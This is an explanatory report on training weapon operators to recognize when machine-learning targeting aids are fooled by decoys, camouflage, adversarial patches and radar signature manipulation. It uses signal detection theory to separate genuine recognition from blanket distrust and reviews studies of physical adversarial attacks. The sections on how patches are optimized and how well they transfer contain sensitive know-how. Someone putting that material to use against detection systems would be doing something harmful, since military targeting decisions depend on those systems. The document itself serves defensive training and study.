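# Training weapon operators to recognize deception of machine-learning targeting in simulated exercises

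## The operator, the targeting aid and the opponent who tries to fool it

A targeting aid is software that searches sensor data for possible military targets, labels what it finds and passes the result to a human operator, who accepts or rejects it before anyone fires a weapon. It uses a classifier, a program trained on many labeled examples to tell one kind of object from another. Armed forces use such aids because their sensors collect far more imagery than people can look at. Opponents try to fool the aids with dummy vehicles, paint, printed patterns and false radar echoes. One possible response is to train operators in simulated exercises, where some players act as the enemy and deceive the aid so that the operator can practice noticing when its output is false.

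The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir for the U.S. military. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that such targeting may move too fast for people to authenticate, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Armies are also investing in deception. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, described deception as an emerging primary task for uncrewed vehicles in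 the Army's new concept of operations.

### One engagement, step by step

A drone photographs the edge of a wood. The classifier, here an object detector, draws a box around each region of the image that might hold something of interest and gives it a label ("tank") and a confidence score, *s*, between 0 and 1. The aid shows the box on the operator's screen only if *s* ≥ τ, a reporting threshold that its developers or users chose beforehand. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) used a person detector whose best threshold on clean photographs, the one that best balanced missed people against false alarms, was about 0.26. At that threshold, the operator would see a box with a score of 0.30 but not one with a score of 0.20.

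Detectors differ widely in the scores they produce, so a score is not a reliable estimate of the probability that the label is right. A score of 0.5 can be high for one detector and mediocre for another. *SAFARI* (2026), a test of automated hazard inspection, set its threshold at 0.12 because its detector gave even clearly visible, well-lit objects less than 0.6.

The operator then checks the aid's output. In Maven, a yellow box marks the labeled object on satellite or drone video. The operator can select the object, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. Each output that the operator accepts or rejects is a case. An area where the aid marks nothing is also a case, since the operator can accept that result and move on, or reject it and search. The operator judges the output using information beyond the label, such as a closer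 look at the picture, knowledge of the area or another sensor. According to *Project Convergence*, Breaking Defense's account of U.S. Army experiments, a radar return, a heat source and an image of a tank from the same spot make a real tank much more likely than an inflatable one.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in which soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps studied satellite images that a program had just scanned for targets. The program flagged a decommissioned tank, the soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes what seems to be the same event, but with an inflatable tank as the target. If that version is right, the aid labeled a balloon as a tank and the exercise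 went as planned, because the balloon stood in for a real vehicle. In war, the same output would be a deceived case, one in which an opponent caused the aid's error.

Passing the target to the launcher took 743 minutes in that exercise and can now take less than one. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the corps developed Maven, reports that Army leaders want firing units to choose or dismiss a thousand targets an hour. If the twenty or so people in the corps's targeting cell split that work evenly, each would have about 72 seconds per decision.

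The confidence threshold determines how many detections the operator sees. Raising it reduces false reports but leaves more real targets unreported. Doug Matty, who directed the Army's AI task force, told Breaking Defense that showing only sufficiently confident detections had sped up the mission, since nobody had to "flood the individual user with a bunch of false detections." But a high threshold also helps an opponent who wants to hide something, because the opponent only has to push the detector's score below it. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports results consistent with this. The success rate of physical attacks on one common detector rose from 67 percent at a threshold of 0.1 to 84 percent at 0.7, and on another from under 5 percent at 0.1 to 81 percent at 0.4. The best threshold can also change with image quality. Becker and colleagues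 found that the best setting for their detector fell from about 0.27 on clean images to about 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones.

### Why an opponent can fool a classifier

Developers train a classifier to recognize tanks by giving it labeled images rather than a written description. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. Any feature that correlates with the labels in those images will help, even if it has little to do with the object itself. For example, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, if all the destroyers in the training images have gray hulls and the container ships have black, blue or green ones, the classifier may learn hull color. A navy could then disguise a destroyer as a container ship by repainting it.

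A much-repeated story about tanks makes the same point. In the version told in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Army researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network supposedly learned something about the surroundings instead of the tanks. The AI Incident Database lists the story as *Incident 29* and marks it as potentially apocryphal, so it is at best an illustration.

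Because the learned feature and the object are separate, an opponent can supply the feature where there is no tank or remove it from a real one. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, attributes this weakness to the fact that engineers did not design these methods to compete with intelligent opponents. In a companion article, AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, he cites researchers at MIT who got a classifier to label machine guns as a helicopter. He also points out that the conditions for such failures are unintuitive to people. An operator therefore cannot judge by eye what will mislead the aid. But people and classifiers rely on partly different features, so a deception built for the software may be obvious to a person who looks at the picture.

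### Showing the false and hiding the real

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes a hypothetical contest in which a Blue side uses AI to search for a valuable enemy asset and a Red side protects it. Red can set out decoys so that Blue's software reports targets that do not exist, hide the real target so that the software misses it, or do both at once.

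An opponent can use a decoy, such as an inflatable tank, to cause a commission error, in which the operator acts on a false report from the targeting aid. The unit may then waste a missile on the decoy, give away its own position, or hit whatever is near the decoy. If the opponent hides a real tank instead, the operator may miss it because the aid did not report it, which is an omission error.

Operators can catch a false detection more easily than a missed target. In the RAND scenario people review the positive detections, and the Naval Institute article also describes systems that alert a human only when they detect something they have been trained to find. A person therefore still reviews a decoy that fools the aid. If the aid misses a tank, it produces no box or prompt, and the operator would have to search the raw imagery to find the tank, which is the labor the aid was meant to save.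 Training against hidden targets has to teach people when to check imagery the aid has not marked, which is a different skill from inspecting a suspicious box and probably a harder one.

Zhang and colleagues also write that enough false reports from decoys will tie up Blue's reviewers, "at least until Blue is forced to ignore the AI system." Red gains in that case even if the reviewers catch every decoy.

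### Four means of deception

The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) defines a decoy as "an imitation in any sense of a person, object, or phenomenon" meant to deceive surveillance devices or mislead the enemy's evaluation. It has to resemble the real thing on the sensor that detects it, which may be a camera, a radar or a radio receiver. Among the simplest decoys are the mannequins in Russian trenches that Miller (2026) reported in November in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*.

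Camouflage makes a real object blend in with its surroundings, as a net in forest colors does for a parked truck. Designers used to consider only human observers, but some now try to fool classifiers. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents mosaic patterns that people cannot distinguish from ordinary mosaics of the same type but that significantly lower a detector's confidence. The paper does not test the patterns on physical objects.

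An adversarial patch is a printed or emitted pattern that an attacker has optimized by computer to make a classifier miss or mislabel an object. A typical example is a brightly patterned board on a vehicle's roof, meant to keep a drone's detector from reporting the vehicle. Patches often stand out to human observers, according to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), but this helps the operator only if something prompts them to look.

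Signature manipulation changes how an object appears to cameras, heat sensors, radar or radio receivers. It can amplify a signature, to make something small seem large or dangerous, or suppress one. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) explains that Russia's unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly, so their radar echo resembles that of an armed Shahed. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, argues that deception should target the whole automated chain of sensing and classification. He presents the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal and says he has not observed it.

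The categories overlap. A Gerbera is a decoy that works through its manipulated radar signature, and a patch can be part of a camouflage scheme.

### Deception and ordinary error

Targeting aids also make mistakes when no enemy is trying to fool them. In one of the *SAFARI* missions, the detector labeled rubble from a collapsed building as a human. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. These are ordinary errors, meaning that no opponent caused them. They tend to occur in particular conditions, such as fog or low contrast, and their timing doesn't depend on whether the operator is about to fire. With enough experience, an operator can learn when to expect them.

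An opponent chooses when and where a deception happens, so deceptions are likely to come where a mistake does the most harm. Once operators learn to spot one trick, the opponent will probably switch to another. Alhajjar adds that military systems will face opponents who have the time and energy to prepare such attacks, often on ground those opponents control. An operator's record with ordinary errors is therefore a poor guide to how well they will handle deception.

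The two can also look identical to the operator, and a good deceiver will make sure they do. The Army manual describes how three German warships escaped from Brest on February 12, 1942. The Germans had jammed the British radar stations at the same time every day until the British operators attributed the interference to the atmosphere. On the day of the escape, the operators saw the jamming and dismissed it because repeated experience had led them to the wrong conclusion.

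### Who plays the enemy in an exercise

A synthetic exercise takes place wholly or partly in a computer simulation. The opposing force, which plays the enemy, may be soldiers or instructors who move simulated vehicles and place simulated decoys, or a program that does so from a script. Many exercises combine simulation with live training. The Scarlet Dragon series, in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, begins with basic simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Simulation is useful for training against deception because the organizers can know in every case whether the aid was right and, if it was wrong, whether the opposing force caused the error.

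There is little time for such training. In 2026, instructors were developing a standardized eight-hour operator course, according to the U.S. Army publication *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. Alhajjar expects people who work alongside AI to recognize an attack and guide the system back to appropriate behavior, but he cites no test of this. No published trial appears to have examined whether exercises teach weapon operators to do it.

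Suppose an operator accepts seven out of ten decoys before an exercise and only two out of ten after it. The operator may have learned what gives a decoy away, such as a tank that shows no heat and has left no tracks. But the operator may instead have become suspicious of the aid and begun rejecting more of everything, including real tanks. Such suspicion can also lead to mistakes. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft carrying the attack plans for Holland and Belgium made a forced landing near Malines in Belgium. According to the Army manual, the Belgian authorities took the genuine plans for a deception because they could not believe the Germans would be so careless. Telling whether the trained operator recognizes decoys or just distrusts the aid therefore requires a count of the real targets the operator rejected as well as the decoys.

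## How to tell recognition from blanket distrust

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of judgment that uses both counts together. Psychologists developed it from studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every faint blip as an aircraft misses few aircraft but also reports a lot of static. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the theory describes a person's judgment by two independent qualities: discrimination, the ability to tell one kind of case from the other, and bias, a tendency to favor one answer. Researchers who train people to recognize false news still disagree about which of the two their training changes.

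The theory also works for deliberate deception. Canfield and colleagues (2016) applied it to phishing in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*. Participants were cautious but still vulnerable because they were not good at telling phishing from real emails. They also performed differently when judging an email than when deciding what to do with it. An exercise should therefore record both whether operators think each output looks suspicious and whether they accept or reject it.

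### Discrimination and criterion

The calculation starts from two rates: *H*, the share of deceived cases the operator rejects, and *F*, the share of honest cases the operator rejects. Neither rate includes ordinary errors, because an operator who rejects one is right to do so but has not recognized any deception by the opponent.

Suppose each case gives the operator some amount of evidence of deception. A tank with a cold engine and no tracks behind it gives a lot. A real tank can give some too, since its crew may have parked it the day before and let it cool. The amounts for honest cases form a bell curve, and those for deceived cases form a second one centered higher up, with some overlap. The operator rejects every case whose evidence exceeds a cutoff. *H* is the share of the deceived curve above the cutoff, and *F* is the share of the honest curve above it.

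Two formulas turn these rates into measures of the operator:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

The function z gives the point below which a given share of the area under a standard bell curve lies, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 percent lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

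Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves. At 0, the operator can't tell decoys from real targets at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the centers. If c is 0, the share of decoys the operator accepts equals the share of real targets they reject. An operator with a positive c needs more evidence to reject a target than one with a c of 0, and an operator with a negative c needs less.

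Rates of 0 and 1 need a correction because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. A common correction replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2*N*) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of cases used to calculate the rate. For example, an operator who rejects all 20 decoys gets an *H* of 0.975 instead of 1.

### Two groups that catch the same number of decoys

Suppose two groups of operators each reject 40 percent of decoys and 10 percent of real targets before training. Each group then goes through a different exercise, and afterwards both reject 70 percent of decoys. The last two rows of the table apply these rates to 1,000 reports from the aid, 50 of decoys and 950 of real targets.

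| | Before training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decoys rejected (*H*) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share of real targets rejected (*F*) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.03 | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.77 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Decoys caught, of 50 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Real targets wrongly rejected, of 950 | 95 | 114 | 304 |

Only group A learned to recognize decoys. Group B's d′ is about the same as before training, and its operators catch more decoys only because they lowered their criterion for calling a report a decoy, which is blanket distrust. Before training, about 17 percent of the reports operators rejected were decoys. That share rises to 23 percent in group A and falls to 10 percent in group B, so a commander would have less reason to believe group B's operators when they call something a fake.

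Group A's criterion also fell, from 0.77 to 0.33. Training can change both measures at once, and a lower criterion doesn't show that training failed. Whether a lower criterion helps depends on how common decoys are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### When an operator should reject

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability when there is deception divided by its probability when there is no deception. If 60 percent of decoys and 10 percent of real tanks show no heat, the absence of heat has a likelihood ratio of 6.

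Let *p* be the share of cases that are deceived. Accepting a case risks the cost of a missed deception, and rejecting it risks the cost of a wrongful rejection. An operator keeps the expected cost lowest by weighing each cost by the probability of incurring it. The resulting rule is to reject when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of a wrongful rejection / cost of a missed deception)

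If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold for rejecting a report is 1 when half the reports are decoys and 19 when 5 percent are. The tank without heat has a likelihood ratio of 6, which is between the two. In an exercise where half the reports are decoys, there is an 86 percent chance that the tank is a decoy, and the operator should reject it. In a field where 5 percent are decoys, the chance is only 24 percent, and the operator should accept it. An operator who learned the right threshold for the exercise would therefore reject too many reports in the field.

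This mistake can outweigh the benefit of better recognition. Suppose an operator with group A's discrimination (d′ = 1.70) uses the best criterion for an exercise with 50 percent decoys. In the field, with 50 decoys in 1,000 reports, that operator would catch 40 decoys but wrongly reject about 188 real targets. With the best criterion for the field, the same operator would catch only about 9 decoys but reject only about 5 real targets, making about 45 errors in total instead of 198. Accepting every report would produce 50 errors. If both kinds of error are equally serious and decoys are rare, even a skilled operator should hardly ever overrule the aid.

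The two errors are unlikely to be equally bad in war, though. Suppose the opponent has altered a civilian truck's signature so that the aid labels it a missile launcher. If attacking the truck is 38 times as bad as letting a real launcher go, the threshold at 5 percent deceived cases falls from 19 to 0.5. The operator should then reject the label even when the evidence is somewhat more typical of a real launcher. In air defense the threshold can rise instead, because dismissing an armed Shahed may mean losing a power station, while firing at an unarmed Gerbera wastes only an interceptor.

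If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, group B does worse than the untrained operators, making 319 errors in 1,000 reports compared with their 125. Group B does less harm overall only if a missed deception is more than about 14 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. At 20 times, the total harm, counted in wrongful rejections, is 695 for the untrained operators, 604 for group B and 414 for group A. So blanket distrust can reduce harm where missed deceptions are serious enough, but recognition reduces it further. The theory doesn't determine how much worse a missed deception is, so commanders and lawyers have to set that ratio, and each operator has to guess it if the exercise doesn't state it.

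Areas that the aid leaves unmarked need a separate calculation because most of them are empty. If one in a thousand hides a tank, and missing a tank is as bad as searching an empty area, the threshold for searching is 999. This means the evidence must be at least 999 times as likely to appear where there is a tank as where there isn't. An operator would need a specific reason to search, such as fresh tracks that end at a tree line.

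### What people do when the thing they are looking for is rare

People adjust their criterion to how often they find something, although they don't compute likelihood ratios. Most of the evidence comes from studies of visual search, in which people look through images for an item such as a weapon in a suitcase. The item corresponds to the decoy, and reporting it corresponds to rejecting the aid's output.

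In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching simulated baggage missed 7 percent of the targets when half the bags contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, recount these figures and add that false alarms were negligible.

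Experts show the effect as well. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found radiologists missed 30 percent of a set of breast cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12 percent of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common. Wolfe told WBUR (2011) that the 30 percent figure did not measure the radiologists' ordinary performance, since the set included many difficult cases, so the relevant result is the difference between the two settings.

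Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which the item appeared in 1 to 30 percent of trials with one in which it appeared in 40 to 60 percent. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher in the rare condition (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Discrimination differed by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The criterion shift was no smaller among professionals than among novices. Its size is less certain than its direction, because fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data and small studies reported the largest shifts, which may indicate publication bias.

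The effect also works in reverse when targets are common, which matters more for an exercise full of decoys. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that the criterion shifted with prevalence while d′ stayed the same. When they put targets in 98 percent of the bags, false alarms rose, according to the abstract quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*.

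Madhavan and colleagues tested whether people carry such a criterion from training into a later task. Students looked at X-ray images of bags for four seconds each and clicked on any dangerous object, such as a metal tool or a piece of sharp glass. Three groups trained on different sets of bags, in which 100%, 50% or 20% contained a dangerous object. Everyone then took the same test, in which 20% of the bags contained one. Nobody knew the rates in advance.

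The second of three studies tested 33 students on new objects from the same two categories. The 100 percent group found 72 percent of the objects, compared with 56 percent for the 50 percent group and 48 percent for the 20 percent group. But it also raised false alarms on 42 percent of the harmless bags, compared with 19 and 17 percent for the other two groups. Its d′ was 0.78, no better than their 1.02 and 1.01. Applying the formula above to the average rates gives criteria of about −0.19, 0.36 and 0.51, so the 100 percent group was now responding like group B.

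In that group's training, no bag was harmless, so the students could not learn what a harmless one looks like. The 50 percent group did not raise significantly more false alarms than the 20 percent group. A third study gave every group the same number of dangerous objects to practice on and produced a similar pattern. False alarm rates were 33, 20 and 16 percent, and the groups did not differ significantly in the share of objects they found. An exercise in which every report is a decoy therefore looks harmful, but the data are much weaker evidence against one in which half are. With about eleven students to a group, though, the studies could easily have missed a moderate effect.

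Telling operators that decoys will be much rarer in the field than in the exercise may not be enough to prevent blanket distrust. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, tested this kind of warning on 48 students who played firefighters in a virtual burning building. Each scene held 25 gas cylinders, and the students had to remove the explosive ones, which they could recognize by their width. Some students trained with about six explosive cylinders per scene. The experimenters then correctly told them to expect far fewer and tested them with about two. They still removed more harmless cylinders than students who had trained with about two. Removing a harmless cylinder took only a little time, so the effect might shrink if the mistake had more serious consequences. Tai and colleagues suggest varying the number of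 hazards during training so that people don't settle on one expectation.

The phishing experiments come closer to the operator's task because the false items were designed to deceive. *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience*, by Cranford, Singh and colleagues, describes a study in which 298 people judged 40 training emails, of which 10, 20 or 30 were phishing. They also judged ten emails before training and ten after, with two phishing emails in each set. Hits and false alarms both rose more among people who had seen more phishing in training. *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, by Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), also varied the feedback. The share of phishing in training changed how readily people called an email phishing, while the type of feedback changed how well they told phishing from genuine emails. Detailed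 feedback worked better than only learning whether the answer was right. Instructors may therefore be able to influence the two measures separately, changing the share of decoys to shift the criterion and explaining each decoy to improve discrimination.

However, feedback after every decision also teaches people how often an item occurs. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by almost one standard deviation more in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right than in experiments with no feedback. Trainees who are told the truth after every decision in an exercise will therefore learn how often decoys appear in that exercise, as well as what they look like.

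In the field, operators may seldom learn whether a target was real, and rarity can then have a different effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people classified items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people included more borderline items in it, the opposite of what happens in most searches. An operator who inspects one box after another and rarely hears the outcome is arguably in a similar position, so a long spell without decoys may not always make operators more trusting.

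A shift in the criterion may not account for every miss either. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people who missed rare items had often seen them but answered too fast. Participants caught many of these mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last response. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches with items in 10 and 50 percent of trials and attributed most misses of rare items to lapses of attention. If an operator accepts a decoy because of haste or inattention, more practice with decoys will not help much, but a confirmation step or a shorter shift might. Instructors can identify the cause by letting operators revise an answer and by recording how long each decision took.

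### When the opponent changes the evidence

All these calculations depend on two bell curves staying fixed, and an opponent has good reason to move one of them. A d′ of 1.70 describes an operator facing a particular set of decoys. If the opponent heats the decoys and drags tracks behind them, the deceived curve moves toward the honest one and d′ falls, even though the operator's skill hasn't changed. If d′ falls to 0.8 and group A's operators keep the same cutoff, they still reject 12 percent of real targets but catch only 35 percent of decoys, down from 70 percent.

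Madhavan and colleagues' results suggest that a drop of this size is realistic. d′ was about 2.0 to 2.6 when the test used the same objects as the training, and about 0.8 to 1.0 when it used new objects from the same categories. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different students, but earlier volunteers had rated the new objects about as easy to find as the training objects. The new objects were not designed to defeat the training, as an opponent's would be.

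Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a more promising method and found that it had a similar limit. They added extra trials with known items and feedback to a search for an otherwise rare item, much as airports project fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. In the first experiment, with 102 students, people found more of the rare items and false alarms did not measurably rise. In the second, people searched for two different letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the extra trials. Practice decoys mixed into an operator's daily work might therefore keep recognition sharp, but mainly for decoys that resemble the practice ones. People also tend to miss rare types of item even when items in general are common. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association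 for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time and 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

The opponent also controls *p*. A brigade might put out no decoys for a month and then a hundred in one night, which would move the best threshold from near infinity to close to 1 before operators had experienced the change. No fixed threshold suits both periods. Intelligence about the opponent's habits can help operators adjust, though the firefighting experiment gives some reason to doubt that this information alone is enough.

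Even if the opponent does nothing new, d′ can be misleading. Its formula treats the two bell curves as equally wide, but decoys may vary more than real vehicles do, since some are crude and some are excellent. A change in the criterion alone can then look like a change in discrimination. Suppose the deceived curve is one and a half times as wide as the honest one and its center lies 1.5 honest standard deviations higher. An operator who rejects 10 percent of real targets will have a calculated d′ of about 1.43. If the same operator merely becomes more suspicious and rejects 32 percent, the calculated d′ falls to about 1.16. Instructors can guard against this by asking operators to grade their suspicion of each case, say from one to six, as well as to accept or reject it. Computing *H* and *F* at every grade gives a curve of possible trade-offs for each operator. If training has improved recognition,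 the operator will catch more decoys at any given rate of wrongful rejection.

Suspicion can also lead an operator to collect more evidence, by zooming in or asking for a radar return, which the theory in its simple form does not account for. An operator who distrusts the aid but checks before rejecting may end up with better discrimination, though more time alone does not guarantee it. In Madhavan and colleagues' second study, the students who had trained only on dangerous bags took 2.59 seconds to find an object in the test, compared with 2.12 seconds for the 20 percent group, and discriminated no better. They could only look longer at the same image, whereas an operator with a second sensor can obtain evidence that the decoy's builder may not have thought to fake.

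## What technical tests show about fooling learned classifiers

Operators can recognize a deception only if it leaves evidence they can see, and whether it does depends on how it fools the classifier. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by outcome. The detector may miss an object, report one that isn't there, or mislabel a real one. Some attacks instead fill the image with false candidates to slow the software.

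### Decoys

An inflatable tank has the outline, turret and long barrel that set tanks apart from trucks, trees and rocks. If the training set had no images labeled as inflatables, "tank" may be the closest label the classifier has. Adding pictures of dummies to the training set probably helps most with dummies of the same kind. If the 18th Airborne Corps exercise did include an inflatable, it passed as a tank although nobody seems to have designed it to fool software.

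The sensor also limits what a person can see. In a satellite image at 30 centimeters per pixel, a seven-meter tank is about 23 pixels long, and seams and wrinkles disappear. But an operator can still use knowledge that the classifier lacks. A tank deserves a second look if it has left no tracks, has stood in the same pose for a week or has no fuel trucks anywhere near it. None of this proves that the tank is a dummy, and an opponent can add tracks, change the pose or park fuel trucks nearby. But each of these takes time and money, so cheap decoys are likely to lack several at once.

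### Camouflage

A camouflage net works on a classifier for much the same reason it works on a person, because it leaves fewer features that distinguish the vehicle from its background. The remaining evidence is often around the vehicle, such as tracks that end at the net or a shadow with a straight edge, or comes from heat, such as a warm engine.

Optimized camouflage covers a vehicle with a pattern that a computer has tuned to weaken a detector's response. A person may still see the vehicle clearly. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) compares a detector's internal responses to normal and camouflaged vehicles. The responses to camouflaged vehicles were weaker, and their peaks were more spread out.

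Such a pattern covers every side of the vehicle, so researchers test it from many directions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes a test on a simulated car, with the camera placed every two degrees around it at eight elevations between ground level and 60 degrees. The researchers then printed their patterns on 1:24 scale models of an Audi and photographed the models.

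Scale models are a reasonable stand-in for distance because a photograph doesn't record absolute size. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give the relation for an object's length in pixels:

L_px = *f* *L* / *d*

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, *L* the object's real length and *d* its distance. A 1:24 model two meters from the camera therefore looks as long as the real car at 48 meters. The relation doesn't cover full-size paint, haze or the movement of an aircraft, so success on a model is weaker evidence than success on a full-size vehicle.

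Operators can't rely on spotting the pattern, since the optimized mosaics described earlier looked to people like ordinary ones. A more useful cue is a vehicle in plain view with no detection box around it.

### How an adversarial patch works

To make a patch, an attacker needs a copy of the aid's classifier or a stand-in for it. A computer pastes a pattern onto pictures of vehicles, runs the classifier on them, and adjusts the pattern slightly to lower the score for "vehicle," repeating this many times. The finished pattern doesn't have to look like anything, because only its effect on the score matters.

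A pattern tuned to one picture may fail as soon as the camera moves. Attackers therefore minimize the average score over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation:

choose δ to minimize the average over *t* of *s*(*t*(*x* + δ))

In this formula, *x* is the original picture, δ is the change the patch makes to it, *t* is a random change of angle, size or light, and *s* is the model's score.

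A pattern that has to work from many views is weaker in each of them. Shrestha and colleagues compared two kinds of pattern on 24 simulated overhead pictures, using a model that labels every pixel. Patterns fitted to individual pictures made the model miss the vehicle in all 24, while a single printable pattern designed to work for every vehicle succeeded in 10. An opponent in the field needs the single pattern, since nobody knows in advance which picture the drone will take.

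The camera also has to capture the pattern clearly. At 5.6 centimeters per pixel, a two-meter decal is about 36 pixels wide, and the camera blends together any detail smaller than a pixel. From twice the height, the decal is only 18 pixels wide. A slanted view squeezes the pattern, and different light changes its colors. In the simulation, the decal made the model lose the vehicle in 69 percent of near-overhead views from 19 to 30 meters, 18 percent from 30 to 40 meters and 4 percent from 50 to 63 meters. Across all heights, the decal's success rate fell from 29 percent within ten degrees of straight down to zero beyond 60 degrees. Light mattered less, with success rates of 17 percent in the morning, 12 percent at midday and 11 percent in the evening.

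These figures come from a model that the attackers could optimize against. An opponent without a copy of the aid has to use a patch made for another model, and how well such patches transfer varies widely. The same decal defeated one unfamiliar model in 77 percent of cases and another in less than 2 percent. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested ten existing patches that other researchers had optimized against three older image classifiers. The patches fooled those three in 26 to 58 percent of cases, but two transformers, a newer type of model, in only about 0.7 percent. Adding random noise to the images, as a poor camera might, raised the figures for the transformers to up to 6 and 11 percent.

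Attackers can still fool the newer models. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, optimized patches directly against two transformers, one of the same design that Kumar and Agarwal tested, and fooled both on more than 99 percent of ordinary photographs. The attacker's knowledge of the model may therefore matter more than the model's age. An army gains some protection by keeping its classifier secret and changing it often, at least until the opponent captures a copy.

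Published success rates can also overstate how well an attack works. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, point out that the usual accuracy measure falls even when the detector splits one person into several boxes or outlines only the upper body. A driver or a weapon operator would still know that somebody was there. They counted an attack as successful only if at least one person in the picture had no box touching them. By that measure, their patch succeeded in 71 percent of pictures on the model it was optimized for and 31 percent on an unfamiliar one. A patch of random colors succeeded in 18 percent on the unfamiliar model, so the optimization added only 13 percentage points.

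Shrestha and colleagues found the same problem with vehicles seen from above. Their optimized decals defeated four object detectors in 3 to 7 percent of cases, but on three of the four, an ordinary decal of the same size was more than half as successful. On a box truck with a featureless roof, the optimized decal improved the pixel-labeling model's outline on average, apparently because almost any object on the roof made the truck look more like a vehicle.

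### The RAND argument and later tests

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested printed patches in the California desert and concluded that the physical attacks were "entirely ineffective." Some of them also wrote the RAND study of operational feasibility. They used a drone to film a Jeep in 22 sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 meters), with and without patches in the scene. They tested four versions of one detector, three of which had extra training on images from satellites, aircraft or a low-flying drone. Sun glare, dust and trees interfered with both the detector and the patches.

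They also argued, independently of this result, that an adversarial attack is a realistic threat only if the opponent has no easier way to achieve the same thing. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a plastic sheet or knock it down. Armies already have cheap ways to hide and imitate vehicles, so an optimized patch would have to work better than a camouflage net or a dummy vehicle to be worth the trouble.

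The field test was limited to one type of detector, one method of attack and one vehicle. The researchers judged some results only qualitatively and warned that they had not explored the possible conditions systematically. A different patch or model might have done better.

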